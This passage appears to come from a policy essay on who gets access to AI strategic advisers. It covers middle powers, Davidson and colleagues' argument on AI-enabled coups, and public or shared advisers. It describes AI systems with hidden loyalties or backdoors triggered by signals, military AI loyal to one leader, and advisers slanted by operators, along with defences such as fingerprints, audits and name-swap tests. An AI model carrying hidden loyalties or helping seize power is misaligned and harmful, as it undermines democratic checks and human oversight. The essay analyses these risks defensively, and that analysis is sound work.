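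Middle powers can also pool their money or their bargaining power. Poorer countries already share expertise for negotiations through the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva, which has given them subsidised legal help in trade disputes since 2001. In *Minding the AI Power Gap*, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023) proposed helping poor countries with data, infrastructure and finance through an AI version of Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for them. Gruver-Barr and LaForge also point out that rich countries have fallen billions of dollars short of their climate finance promises, which is a reason to doubt they would pay for this. Advisers are harder to share than vaccines, because a dose doesn't help one country bargain against its neighbour. Islands that sell fishing rights in the same ocean, for example, would have to agree on a common price before they could safely share a negotiating adviser,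 and any of them could gain by undercutting that price.

The remaining option is to bargain for access to the best foreign models. A large market gives a country something to offer. Raw materials and data help less, according to *AI's Political Impact*, because a country that mines a mineral but can't process it has little leverage, and its data may be too fragmented to be useful. Even the EU, a bloc of 27 countries, negotiated with Anthropic for months and got a version that was no longer the newest. According to Info.sk, one open question in June was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. That access could itself be a security risk. "Trusted partner" status would probably also limit a government's political freedom, because a government that could lose the status has a reason to avoid offending Washington.

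A state that wants help with treaties can reasonably accept an older version, but an older version is a poor choice for finding the flaws in a power grid before an attacker with the newer one does. A middle power could therefore negotiate for access to cyber models and get its strategic advice from a model it can run itself. The island can't bargain with Washington on its own, but it can keep a substitute model, store its lowest price on paper, and hire a fifth negotiator.

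## Exclusive access and the seizure of power

A president who wins the budget dispute every year has gained power, but the legislature can still refuse the next budget and voters can still elect someone else. A president who spends the money without approval and has soldiers keep legislators out of the building has seized power, and the people who lost out no longer have legal means of reversing it. A better AI adviser could help with either.

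In practice, the border between ordinary politics and a seizure of power is blurred. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described two kinds of coup to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes over abruptly and illegally. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office lawfully removes the checks on his power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists, until nothing can stop him. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. That coup can't be dated to a single day. The first years of an executive coup can look like ordinary hard-fought politics, so counting a president's victories won't show whether one is under way.

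### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of other people, including soldiers, officials and workers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that could replace all these people would remove that protection. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025. They would surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could also control robots.

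There might be a great many such systems. Using figures from Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could carry out about 10^23 calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million (10^23 / 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 / 10^13) copies, more than any president has on staff.

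Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. This is most dangerous in the armed forces, where a commander-in-chief can plausibly say that robots should follow his orders as soldiers do. But soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal orders, and a robot will refuse only if someone has trained it to. A government that fears a war may deploy the robots before anyone has settled whether they will refuse illegal orders.

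AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought it while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a signal appears, though the deceptions are crude. The danger grows once AI systems do most AI research, because a chief executive could then tell one generation of models to build the loyalty into the next, and no employee would need to know.

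The remaining factor is exclusive access, which exists when a few people can use a capability that is unavailable to anyone who could check them. It could arise because fewer companies can afford to compete, because the first company to automate its research gains a large lead, or because a government merges AI projects into one. It could also arise inside a company. Today many employees use the newest model because they need it for their work. If AI did that work, the company might restrict the model to a handful of executives, who could also conceal how good it was.

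### What strategic advice adds

A leader who alone commanded a huge, skilled AI workforce could use it to win elections by wide margins, spread targeted disinformation, choose allies, exploit gaps in the law and dismantle checks on their power while keeping each step deniable. Human strategists can attempt all of this too, but they are few, and they can refuse or leak. Davidson told Filan that aspiring autocrats also need an ideology that their supporters can believe in, which limits how openly they can grab power. A leader who depended on fewer people would have less need to persuade anyone.

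The evidence for these abilities is uneven. Searching for weak points in the law mostly means reading and comparing long texts, which AI already does cheaply, so this ability seems the least speculative. A legislature with the same tool could look for the same gaps and close them first. There is some experimental evidence for propaganda, since AI out-persuaded elite debaters in the British study, although most of the effect on opinions faded within months. The evidence is weaker for choosing allies, because AI negotiators often failed to exploit what they knew about the other side.

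An AI adviser might even give a leader the idea of a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some leaders would consider one only after a very capable model, trained to help with any request, advised them that seizing power was the best way to achieve their aims and offered a plan for doing it without getting into trouble. If so, keeping such models away from leaders would prevent some coups by leaders who had not yet considered one.

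Exclusive advice would also strengthen the other two risk factors. A head of state could ask an AI adviser how to get the armed forces to accept systems that answer to him, and whether those systems were loyal enough to back him in a crisis. The adviser could also search for a legal pretext that human officers would not take seriously but that AI trained to follow the letter of the law could accept. Hidden loyalties depend more on technical skill than on advice, but they could also corrupt the advice itself. If most officers relied on one AI system, whoever secretly controlled it could have every copy advise them to take the same side.

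Davidson and colleagues say they don't know how far AI will surpass people at strategy. They note that adding researchers helps a great deal in technology but adding political strategists seems to help less, so a million copies of an AI may not produce a political genius. Davidson also expects AI to master strategic planning later than coding or mathematics, because political plans give developers little quick feedback to train on.

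### Whether advice is enough

Filan asked whether a head of state could carry out a coup with only one of the two main ingredients, loyal military AI or exclusive access. Davidson thought that loyal military AI could be enough by itself, because once the robots obey one person, the strategy is obvious and needs no brilliant adviser. He found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough. The leader would most likely use it to get loyal systems into the armed forces and the government. Without those systems, the leader would need something closer to science fiction, such as secret automated factories that quickly produced new weapons.

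Advice therefore multiplies other kinds of power. Suppose the president, the head of an AI company and a newly elected legislator all had the same adviser, and nobody else had one. The president already commands an army and a budget, and people are used to obeying presidential orders. The executive has money and machines but no soldiers, and needs officials to buy the company's products. The legislator has only one vote, though over twenty years the adviser might help her become party leader and then president. Voters or colleagues could refuse her each office along the way, and she would become dangerous at about the time she became president.

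A coup doesn't need a large force, however. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when the rest of the army stayed out, often because other units believed the coup had already succeeded. A leader therefore wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Davidson thinks perhaps 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

### How large and how lasting a lead must be

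Dismantling a constitution usually takes several victories, and the defenders may need only one. Suppose that a president must win five contests over the checks on his office, one a year, and that losing any of them stops him. In the simple contest formula, he wins each with a 60% chance if the two sides have equally good advisers, and 82% if an exclusive adviser triples only his strength. (The numbers are invented, and treating the contests as independent is generous to the defenders, who would probably lose heart.)

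| How long the president's exclusive lead lasts | Chance of winning all five contests |
|---|---|
| No lead | 8% |
| One year | 11% |
| Three years | 20% |
| Five years | 37% |

A short lead adds little here because the opponents catch up before the president finishes. It matters more if he can use it to gain a permanent advantage. If the first contest decides whether he alone controls the army's AI systems, winning it may settle the other four. Defenders should therefore worry more about which decisions fall within a lead than about its average length.

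Some trends shorten AI developers' leads. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year. Matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $110 million in two years. The number of groups building near-frontier models also grew, from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, and theft might spread models further. Davidson and colleagues still expect fewer leading projects in the long run, because the cost of training a frontier model grows by an estimated 2.5-fold a year.

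Automated research could matter more than any of this. Davidson gives a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If so, a company four months ahead would have an enormous lead in quality. But elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now, and opponents who saw what was happening might use that time to block decisions. Leaders who can hide a model's real ability are therefore more dangerous than leaders who are only ahead.

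### Reasons for doubt

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% but called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining a couple of uncertain steps, each about 40% likely, which together give 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or the government could stage a coup. The estimate is an opinion about events that have never happened.

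Most of the doubts he raised with Filan concern a coup by a company. Any loyalty the company hid in its model would have to survive tests that nobody has invented yet, because someone with better methods might find it five years later in a surviving copy. Employees mix with the rest of society and would probably tell someone if the company asked them to help with a coup. Armies check what they buy, partly because they fear foreign spies, and a modern force would run on hundreds of different AI systems, which would be hard to corrupt all at once.

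Rival developers would help too. Even two independent companies could examine each other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's system shut down a robot controlled by the other's. As a further deterrent, Filan suggested that an executive who managed to create an AI system with a secret goal should wonder whether it had another secret goal of its own. Davidson was not convinced, since the company might have good tests that outsiders lacked, but he accepted that a company worried about this would be slower to push its systems into the armed forces.

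These checks would restrain a president much less. A president can say openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, so there would be no secret for employees to reveal and no hidden loyalty to detect. Rival companies help only if at least one of them refuses to supply the president. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands over autonomous weapons, but another supplier could accept such terms.

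Foreign states are a weaker safeguard. Davidson and colleagues treat them mainly as a force that could stop a new ruler from holding power forever, provided the ruler's country did not come to dominate them. Foreign states could do little to stop the coup itself. Davidson told Filan that he was not excited about countries intervening in one another's affairs. He was most pessimistic about China and Russia, where the leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power and could push through AI systems loyal to them.

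### Measures that concentrate power themselves

After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, some readers of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that its warning about exclusive access had come true. One worry was that such a model lets a smaller group cause serious disruption at a critical moment. That is plausible, but the published scenario of a coup by hacking also requires an army that makes wide use of autonomous weapons, and Mythos did not create such an army. Mythos was also known for hacking and had no comparable reputation for political strategy.

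Project Glasswing gave defenders the model first, which made attacks on their systems harder and so should have made a coup by hacking harder too. Critics objected that it also left one private company to decide whose systems were important enough to protect, and that a group planning a coup would have an obvious reason to pressure or infiltrate that company. They added that *AI-Enabled Coups* gives no clear way to tell a responsible restricted release from the exclusive access it warns about. They have a point, since the same list of approved users could fit either.

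A single government project could have strong security and formal checks, but it would leave the country with one source of advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless other dangers require it. Davidson thought that a carefully designed single project might still be safer than today's loosely supervised companies, and that several regulated projects would probably be safer than either.

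Training AI systems to obey the law, which seems the most neutral safeguard, still requires someone to interpret the law. If the systems follow the private intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers gain too much power, and if they defer completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider having AI predict what the committee would say if its members acted in good faith, though they admit that this is hard to define. They have more confidence in testing the rules beforehand against a vast number of strange cases.

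Filan raised the opposite objection, that a country can be too stable. American independence was presumably illegal under British law, and an army of perfectly law-abiding machines would have helped prevent it. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. Human soldiers decide in the moment whom to support in a constitutional crisis, but an automated army would follow a decision that someone had built in years earlier. This is a real drawback, though anyone planning a coup could exploit a rule that let machines break the law for a good cause.

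### A lawful president with the only good adviser

Suppose an elected president has an AI adviser far better than anyone else's, bought under an ordinary contract. It helps him win a budget dispute and then a large majority at the next election, and nobody breaks the law. Calling this a coup would be wrong and would make the word less useful for describing real coups. Presidents have long had advice that others lacked, such as intelligence briefings.

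Davidson and colleagues would still object to part of it, since they propose that government AI should serve the public and not a party or a politician's campaign. That line is hard to draw in the budget dispute, because the president's staff may ask the AI both how large a cut the environmental agency can survive, which is government business, and which legislators fear losing their seats, which is politics.

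It would be better to draw the line at decisions that affect whether others can remove or restrain the president. If he uses the adviser to win a budget vote, legislators can try again next year with a better adviser of their own. His opponents may never get that chance if he uses it to change how judges are appointed, who runs elections or who controls the army's machines, or if he stops them from buying an adviser. A country could require the opposition's consent or a long delay for those decisions, even when each step is lawful. The rule would sometimes hold up a good reform, and people would argue over which decisions it covered, but no one would have to prove that the president was planning a coup.

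### A company that withholds a dangerous model

Suppose a company finds that its newest model is exceptionally good at both hacking and strategy. It keeps the model from the public because of the hacking. Thirty employees have access, but no regulator does. This is exclusive access by the definition, even if all thirty want only to prevent harm. Publishing the model would end the exclusivity but would also give criminals a hacking tool.

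The company can avoid much of this conflict by selling a version that gives good strategic advice but refuses to attack computer systems. Davidson and colleagues think that sharing strategic ability widely is unlikely to be catastrophic, with extremely strong persuasion as the main possible exception. If an ability is too dangerous to share widely, they want several independent parties to have access to it, or at least to see records of how others use it.

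Unlike the list of thirty names, those records would show whether the chief executive asks the model how to defeat a regulator or win over a president. A company that withholds a model for safety has no need to let him do so. If the restriction covers him too, and an outsider can verify this, the model gives nobody a strategic lead. If he is exempt, he can use the model while everyone who might have used it to check his power cannot.

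## Public and shared advisers, and how they can be compromised

Davidson and colleagues propose that access to AI with strategic ability should normally be shared widely, so that no executive has sole access to the best adviser. Where wide sharing would lead to misuse or disruption, they would still give access to the developer's employees and board, its auditors, every political party and foreign governments.

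Institutions can get a good adviser in several ways without anyone publishing the model behind it. A government or non-profit can fund and run an adviser for anyone to use. Rival institutions can agree on terms for a shared adviser. A law or contract can guarantee legislatures, courts and regulators access to companies' best models. Or a public body can grant computing time and let the recipients choose what to run on it.

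| Design | Gap it mainly closes | Who usually pays | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public adviser | Availability | Taxpayers and donors | The body that runs it |
| Shared adviser | Quality, among the rivals that share it | The rivals jointly | A board they appoint together |
| Guaranteed access | Quality | The institution, or the company | The company |
| Compute grant | Quantity | Taxpayers, and companies that donate time | Whoever picks the recipients |

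None of these gives an office the staff and habits it needs to use advice well, so Congress would still need something like the training office Aubrey Wilson proposes.

### Public models in late 2026

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose training data, code and weights anyone can inspect. They released version 1.5 in July 2026. Public AI offers it to anyone through a chat website, and a smaller version needs no login (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). A legislative aide could therefore use it even if their office has not paid for an AI adviser.

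Apertus becomes a strategic adviser only when somebody builds one on top of it. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a tool close to this, which the Basel news outlet Bajour made. Bajour's journalists can use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, trace a politician's positions over time and find past statements that don't fit later actions. Bajour is making its tools available to other newsrooms. In the budget dispute, an aide with a similar tool might find that the president praised the environmental agency's inspectors five years ago.

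The Swiss model Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Other testers also found gaps. The digital agency Liip tried Apertus in a tool that answers Zurich residents' questions. Version 1.5 was better than the first at following instructions and at declining to answer when it lacked information, but it still lagged on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not yet used it for clients.

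The gap is partly due to the developers publishing their training data and respecting copyright, which keeps them from using some of the data that private companies use. The project's leader says the project isn't trying to compete with frontier models. A model that is two years behind can still search transcripts, but the legislature would be unwise to rely on it to outbid the president for a wavering member.

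Donors are also funding a larger effort, Current AI, a non-profit organisation supported by France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. It has commitments of $400 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*), about a sixth of its five-year goal of $2.5 billion (EPFL, *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*). Its first product, Alpha Chat, is an experimental chatbot that contributors built on Apertus in seven weeks. EPFL makes Apertus but doesn't run the chatbot or manage its users' data. This separation is useful because the people who could slant the model can't see who is asking what.

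Other governments have paid for models that public bodies can build on. Portugal launched Amália in July 2026 with €5.5 million of EU recovery money, according to CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push*. That is less than the Congressional Budget Office is seeking for one year of information technology. Business Standard's *BharatGen unveils Param2 17B multilingual MoE model under sovereign AI push* (2026) reports that India's BharatGen programme released a 17-billion-parameter model in February, with governance among its intended uses. Faisal's *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (2026) reports that the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B on 3 December. Its weights take up about 18 gigabytes, so an ordinary workstation could run it. But Prelude is a base model, which continues text and is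 not yet trained to follow instructions, so it would need further training before an aide could ask it for advice.

A state-funded model strengthens checks on the executive only if the institutions responsible for those checks can use it too. One of the first uses of Amália is decision-support tools for the Portuguese Navy, which is part of the executive. In January 2025 the British government announced Parlex, a tool that searches decades of parliamentary debate to help officials get bills through both houses. An opposition party could use the same records to prepare against those bills, but it would need its own tool.

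Sharp and colleagues raise the idea of "universal basic agency", which, like universal basic income, would give every citizen a right to a minimum, here a minimum level of help from autonomous AI systems. They leave open whether the state should run these agents or subsidise private ones, and how good the agents would have to be. A subsidy would probably get people a better model sooner, but it would send public money to the companies whose influence is part of the problem.

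Sharp and colleagues also suggest studying public investment in agent infrastructure, the systems an agent needs to act, such as databases and standard ways of connecting to other software. Whoever controls this infrastructure can favour some agents over others. If a government published every agency's accounts in a standard format that any AI system could read, the legislature could replace its adviser in a day without losing access to the accounts. These proposals are part of a research agenda, and Sharp and colleagues have not tested them.

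### One adviser for rivals

A shared adviser gives both sides the same quality of advice by design. It doesn't remove the advantage of a side that has secret files, but it can settle some questions that both sides need answered. If it publishes a single estimate of what closing the environmental agency would save, the president and the legislature can argue about whether the saving is worth it instead of how large it is. The Congressional Budget Office already does this with human analysts. Forethought imagines something similar for the public, a new and verifiably neutral website that would analyse politically sensitive situations. No executive and legislature are publicly known to share an AI strategic adviser yet.

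Countries could also share an adviser. Davidson and colleagues suggest international agreements modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. But in 1946 an American law cut Britain off from most of that work. Partners in a joint AI project could be cut off in the same way if the machines and the model stayed in the strongest country. They would be safer from this if each held a complete working copy, but the model would then be easier to steal because it would be kept in more places. OpenEuroLLM avoids the problem by publishing everything, which would be much riskier for a frontier model with dangerous abilities.

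If the president's office pays the whole cost of a shared adviser, the president can threaten to stop paying during a dispute. If the two sides split the cost equally, a poor party may not be able to afford its half. Having each side pay in proportion to its budget, several years ahead, would avoid both problems, but somebody would still have to enforce the payments.

### Guaranteed access to the best models

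Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the United States government their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The purpose is to check for threats to national security, and nothing suggests that officials use the 30 days to get political advice. But the executive could be tempted to use its early access that way, and the legislature would not know what questions it had asked.

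Access would be more equal if the legislature got each model on the same day an executive office started using it, with the same limits and the same computing budget per employee. Governments could write this rule into their contracts with AI companies, which Davidson and colleagues consider a fairly practical way to divide influence. O'Keefe and colleagues go further and raise the possibility that, because AI favours the executive by default, keeping the constitutional balance might require the other branches, especially the courts, to get better AI faster than they otherwise would.

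Giving 100 committee staff as much computing as the median OpenAI researcher uses would cost a manageable sum, about $15 million a year at customer prices. Most would never use that much, because reading accounts and testing offers takes far less computing than building AI.

A right to use "the best model" is hard to enforce, because a company can have a better model that outsiders don't know about. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose the abilities of all their models, including those that only their own staff use. A small country may not be able to insist on access at all. Sharp and colleagues warn that developers might leave small jurisdictions with burdensome rules, and having no adviser would be worse than having a mediocre one. Legislatures in large markets face less risk, since few AI companies would give up the American or European market to avoid providing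 100 subscriptions.

### Public compute grants

Grants of computing time are the most established of the four designs, but they go mainly to researchers. The US programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024 with help from over 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent. NSF has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre for NAIRR, according to Bruch (2026).

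California has made less progress. *CA SB53*, a 2025 state law, set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the cluster depends on money that the legislature would still have to approve.

The European plan is much larger. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes up to seven very large computing centres, funded by up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. The call for bids closed on 12 November 2026, and the organisers expect to choose the winners by early 2027. Each centre should open within 18 months of signing its contract, so some may not be ready until 2029. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time from the centres together with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing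 body. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) lists public authorities among the intended users, which might include a parliament or a regulator, though the plan is mainly meant to help companies and researchers build AI.

A small share of such a programme would be enough to run advisers for the institutions that check governments. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour) on four European supercomputers. A server with eight chips running continuously uses about 70,000 GPU hours a year, so one percent of the grant would run it for about 17 months. A legislature could use that server to run several hundred simulations of the budget dispute whenever it liked.

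Whoever chooses the recipients of a grant has some power over them. An opposition party that wants to examine a thousand possible budget deals doesn't have a research project, and a government-appointed committee may be slow to accept its application. Automatic shares for parliaments, courts and auditors would avoid this. Companies also have influence over the programmes. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft are among NAIRR's partners, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chipmakers to get hardware for the gigafactories.

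### How questions reveal a strategy

A legislature's questions to a public adviser can reveal its plans, as a regulator's questions to a company can. If legislative staff ask in one afternoon how a 10% cut could spare the inspectors and which members would vote against it, anyone who reads the questions can tell that the legislature is preparing to accept the cut. A president who learns this has no reason to offer a smaller one.

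The best protection is a private instance, a separate copy of the adviser that runs on machines the institution controls and sends nothing back to the operator. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses something like this for translation. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a version of the smaller Apertus model that Artificialy adapted for the canton. The canton's migration office handles personal documents that it would rather not send to a commercial provider. A legislature could protect its strategy in the same way.

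Private instances are easy to set up with a model that anyone can download, but people with guaranteed access to a company's best model will usually have to send the company their questions and trust its promises about how it handles them. Alpha Chat lets users delete all their data with one click, which helps, but they can't check that every copy is gone.

An institution can also hide its real question among false ones. If the legislature asks about ten cuts and cares about only one, an eavesdropper who knows nothing else has a one in ten chance of picking the right one. At $8 a forecast, the nine false questions cost $72. The protection fails if the staff ask follow-up questions only about the cut they care about, as busy people probably will.

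Privacy also makes the adviser worse in one respect, because separate instances would not share a library of past findings like the one that improved FutureSearch's forecasts. The institutions could pool their old questions once the dispute was over, perhaps after a year. This would reveal little about that dispute, but the president's staff would learn how the legislature thinks, and next year's dispute may be very similar.

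The harder conflict is between confidentiality and safety. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to review how people use powerful AI systems, since a request that looks innocent alone may look suspicious alongside others. But a president would have strong reasons to want to read a log of everything the legislature asked. One compromise is for each institution to keep its own log and have an automatic monitor alert outsiders only to narrowly defined threats, such as an attempt to break into a voting system. Somebody still has to decide what triggers an alert, and a government could define "threats to public order" so broadly that the monitor reports an opposition party for planning a strike.

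### Slanted advice

When many offices share one AI adviser, a single change can slant the advice to all of them, whereas a saboteur would have to corrupt separate advisers one at a time. The operator, a hacker, a foreign spy or a disgruntled employee could make that change. The slant might be too small to notice in any single answer. For example, an adviser that always put the legislature's chance of winning a standoff a few percentage points too low would encourage it to settle early every year.

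Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as its training ends. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and changing even one weight changes it. If the president's office, the legislature and a court each keep the code, any of them can later check whether anyone has altered the weights. The fingerprint doesn't show that the model was honest when training ended, and it doesn't cover the operator's instructions to the model or the software that finds documents for it. In Liip's tests, Apertus gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because the search system hadn't picked the most recent source. A saboteur could cause similar errors on purpose by making the search system skip inconvenient reports, and the fingerprint would still match.

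Outside audits can examine more than a fingerprint does. Davidson and colleagues think that to find a hidden loyalty, auditors need the model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code with a record of every change. Private companies rarely allow this. The builders of Apertus publish the data, source code, logs and intermediate versions, so anyone can audit the model without permission, but few groups have the skill to do so. Nobody yet has a reliable method for finding a well-hidden loyalty, and auditing one version reveals little about the next. O'Keefe and colleagues' open questions include how to detect such back doors in government systems and how an AI system could audit others without revealing secrets.

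A published track record shows how often the adviser's forecasts come true. Forethought recommends publishing where a tool does well and where it does badly, which would stop a good average from hiding poor results on budget disputes. But a small bias takes many forecasts to detect. Suppose an operator shifts forecasts by five percentage points in the president's favour, on questions where the true chance is about 50%. With 400 resolved questions, the measured success rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the shift would only just stand out. A shift of 20 points would show up after about 25 questions. Most legislatures have one budget dispute a year, so a track record helps them detect crude tampering but gives them almost no protection against careful tampering on the questions they care about most.

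A quicker test doesn't have to wait for results. The legislature invents a budget dispute, asks the adviser who will win, then swaps the two sides' names and asks again. If the adviser gives "the president" a 60% chance in the original, it should give "the legislature" about 60% in the swapped version. Several hundred such pairs would cost little and would reveal a fairly small bias. The disputes have to be invented so that only the names differ between versions, since real presidents do have advantages. A saboteur who knows about the test could limit the slant to real disputes, so the invented ones must look real.

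### Errors that everyone shares

An honest adviser can still make mistakes, and everyone who relies on it will then share them. Today the president's budget office may think that closing the agency would save $2 billion while the legislature's analysts think it would save $500 million. The disagreement is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. If both use the same adviser and it misreads a pension obligation, they will agree on $2 billion and have no such reason to check the estimate.

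A shared adviser would probably underestimate AI progress, as forecasts usually have, and pass that error on to the president, the legislature, the courts and the regulators in the same year.

Using several suppliers is the obvious defence, but they may be less independent than they look. Swissinfo reports more than a hundred derivative versions of Apertus, including one from Singapore's SEA-LION project for Southeast Asian languages. Two governments could buy advisers from different companies and still get the same mistakes because both advisers derive from the same model. Even separately built models learn from much of the same public text.

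A legislature can test whether two advisers make the same mistakes before it pays for the second. It can give both of them 200 questions whose answers became known only after their training data ends. Suppose each gets 40 badly wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both fail on about eight of the same questions. If they share 30 failures, the second adviser mostly repeats the first one's errors. The test works less well for unusual questions, because an institution may not have 200 resolved examples of them and the advisers' errors on them are probably the most closely related.

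An operator could also preserve disagreement within a single service by running two unrelated models and always showing both answers and the gap between them. Users would find this annoying, since most people want one number. But if the answers are far apart, a committee knows where to send a human analyst.

### Capture by whoever pays

A government that funds a public adviser can compromise it without falsifying its answers, either by appointing a friendly director or by keeping it on an old model while ministries buy better ones. The second method is hard to object to because it looks like saving money. If ministers get a new model every year and the public adviser gets one every five years, an opposition that relies on the public adviser will slowly fall behind.

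Long-term funding helps protect public advisers. A five-year award like the one for NAIRR's operations centre lasts longer than a presidential term, although a determined government can find ways to cancel it. Having several donors also helps, since Current AI could lose one and keep working. But one of its donors, Google DeepMind, develops frontier models itself and may not want a free rival to become too good. Sharp and colleagues also discuss giving public agents a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act only in the user's interest. Users could then sue over slanted advice, but they would first have to show that it was slanted, which raises the same difficulties as audits and track records.

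Sharp and colleagues also warn that a government that backs a single company to give everyone access may become dependent on that company and weaken competition. Public money would then increase the concentration it was meant to reduce. Voters might object if the company were foreign, but a national champion would be almost as hard to replace.

The most practical safeguard is to make it easy for users to switch services. At least two organisations, Public AI and Current AI, already run services on Apertus, and its licence lets others start more. If a government captured one of them, users could move to another within days. Replacing the source of new versions would be harder, because training Apertus takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. Swissinfo reports that people disagree about whether it should. A government that controls those resources could withhold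 them and leave every service running on an ageing model.

### The same adviser for government and opposition

Suppose a parliament's library runs one AI adviser for all parties. The government has a small majority and wants to cut the environmental agency's budget by a third. Its party managers and the opposition both want to know which of the governing party's members might rebel, so they would ask the same adviser about the same ten people.

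Opposing parties could plausibly use the same AI adviser. In England, barristers from the same chambers often represent opposite sides of a lawsuit, and clients accept this because each barrister works separately and keeps confidences. Parties sharing an AI adviser would need similar assurances, but they would have to check these themselves because an AI can't be disbarred for breaking them.

The opposition's main fear is that the government can read its questions. Parliament can reduce the risk by giving each side its own machines and letting only the opposition's technicians hold the passwords to the opposition's machines. The opposition can also test for spying by spending a week asking the adviser detailed questions about a government member who has no intention of rebelling, then watching whether the party managers suddenly start visiting her. If they do, somebody is probably reading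 the questions, but if they don't, the test proves little, since a careful government would wait before acting.

The opposition also has to know that it gets the same adviser as the government, not a version with less computing power. The fingerprint covers only the model. To check the rest, each side can put the same 50 questions to its own copy, with random variation switched off and before either side has added private files, and then compare answers. Tiny differences are normal because machines don't all calculate identically, but if one copy's answers are consistently shorter or poorer, the side using it has reason to demand an explanation. Both sides should mix the questions in with ordinary work, or the operator could recognise them and provide the full version only for the test.

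The government's copy may read cabinet papers and unpublished accounts, which must not reach the opposition's copy. Running the two on separate machines would prevent this as long as neither copy learns from its users and passes on what it learns. The government can test for leaks by planting a false figure in its own files and seeing whether the opposition repeats it. The government also risks embarrassment. If the adviser says that a planned cut will fail and someone leaks the answer, the press will report that the government's own adviser opposes its policy. Ministers who expect this will take their important questions to a private chatbot, and parliament's adviser will serve only the opposition.

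The government and the opposition both need the adviser to be fair, so they should write the invented disputes for the name-swapping test and run them together. If the adviser passes, the two sides can reasonably let it produce a single public estimate of what the cut would save, using accounts that both can see. The opposition needs help only to check that the government has shared all the accounts, because it doesn't know which files exist. A parliamentary auditor with a legal right to search the ministry could confirm that none are missing.

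Strategy is more delicate, because if the opposition gives its copy only public records and follows the advice faithfully, the government can predict the opposition's next move by asking its own copy the same question. The opposition can make itself less predictable by adding what it knows privately about the ten members, and by choosing at random when two plans look equally good.

Finally, the opposition needs to know that the adviser will still be available in the week of the vote. A majority can cut the library's budget or order a security review at a convenient moment. A law that forbids changes during a budget session would help, but the same majority could repeal it. A spare copy at party headquarters is more dependable, if the model's licence allows one. A model from an unrelated supplier would be better still, because it would also give the opposition a second opinion on which of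 the ten members to approach.

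## Openly released advisers and the misuse they allow

An opposition party can keep a backup AI adviser at its headquarters only if someone lets it copy one. Developers and forecasters publish several different things that people call "open", and what a poorly funded office gains depends on which one it gets.

Some developers publish code and methods for using a closed model, which people can access only through its owner's service. A legislative aide could copy a successful forecasting program, or the method that let a small model beat a larger one on Polymarket questions, and save months of work. But the program still needs the closed model, so the aide's office has to pay for each question, the owner may be able to read it, and the program may work less well when the owner replaces the model.

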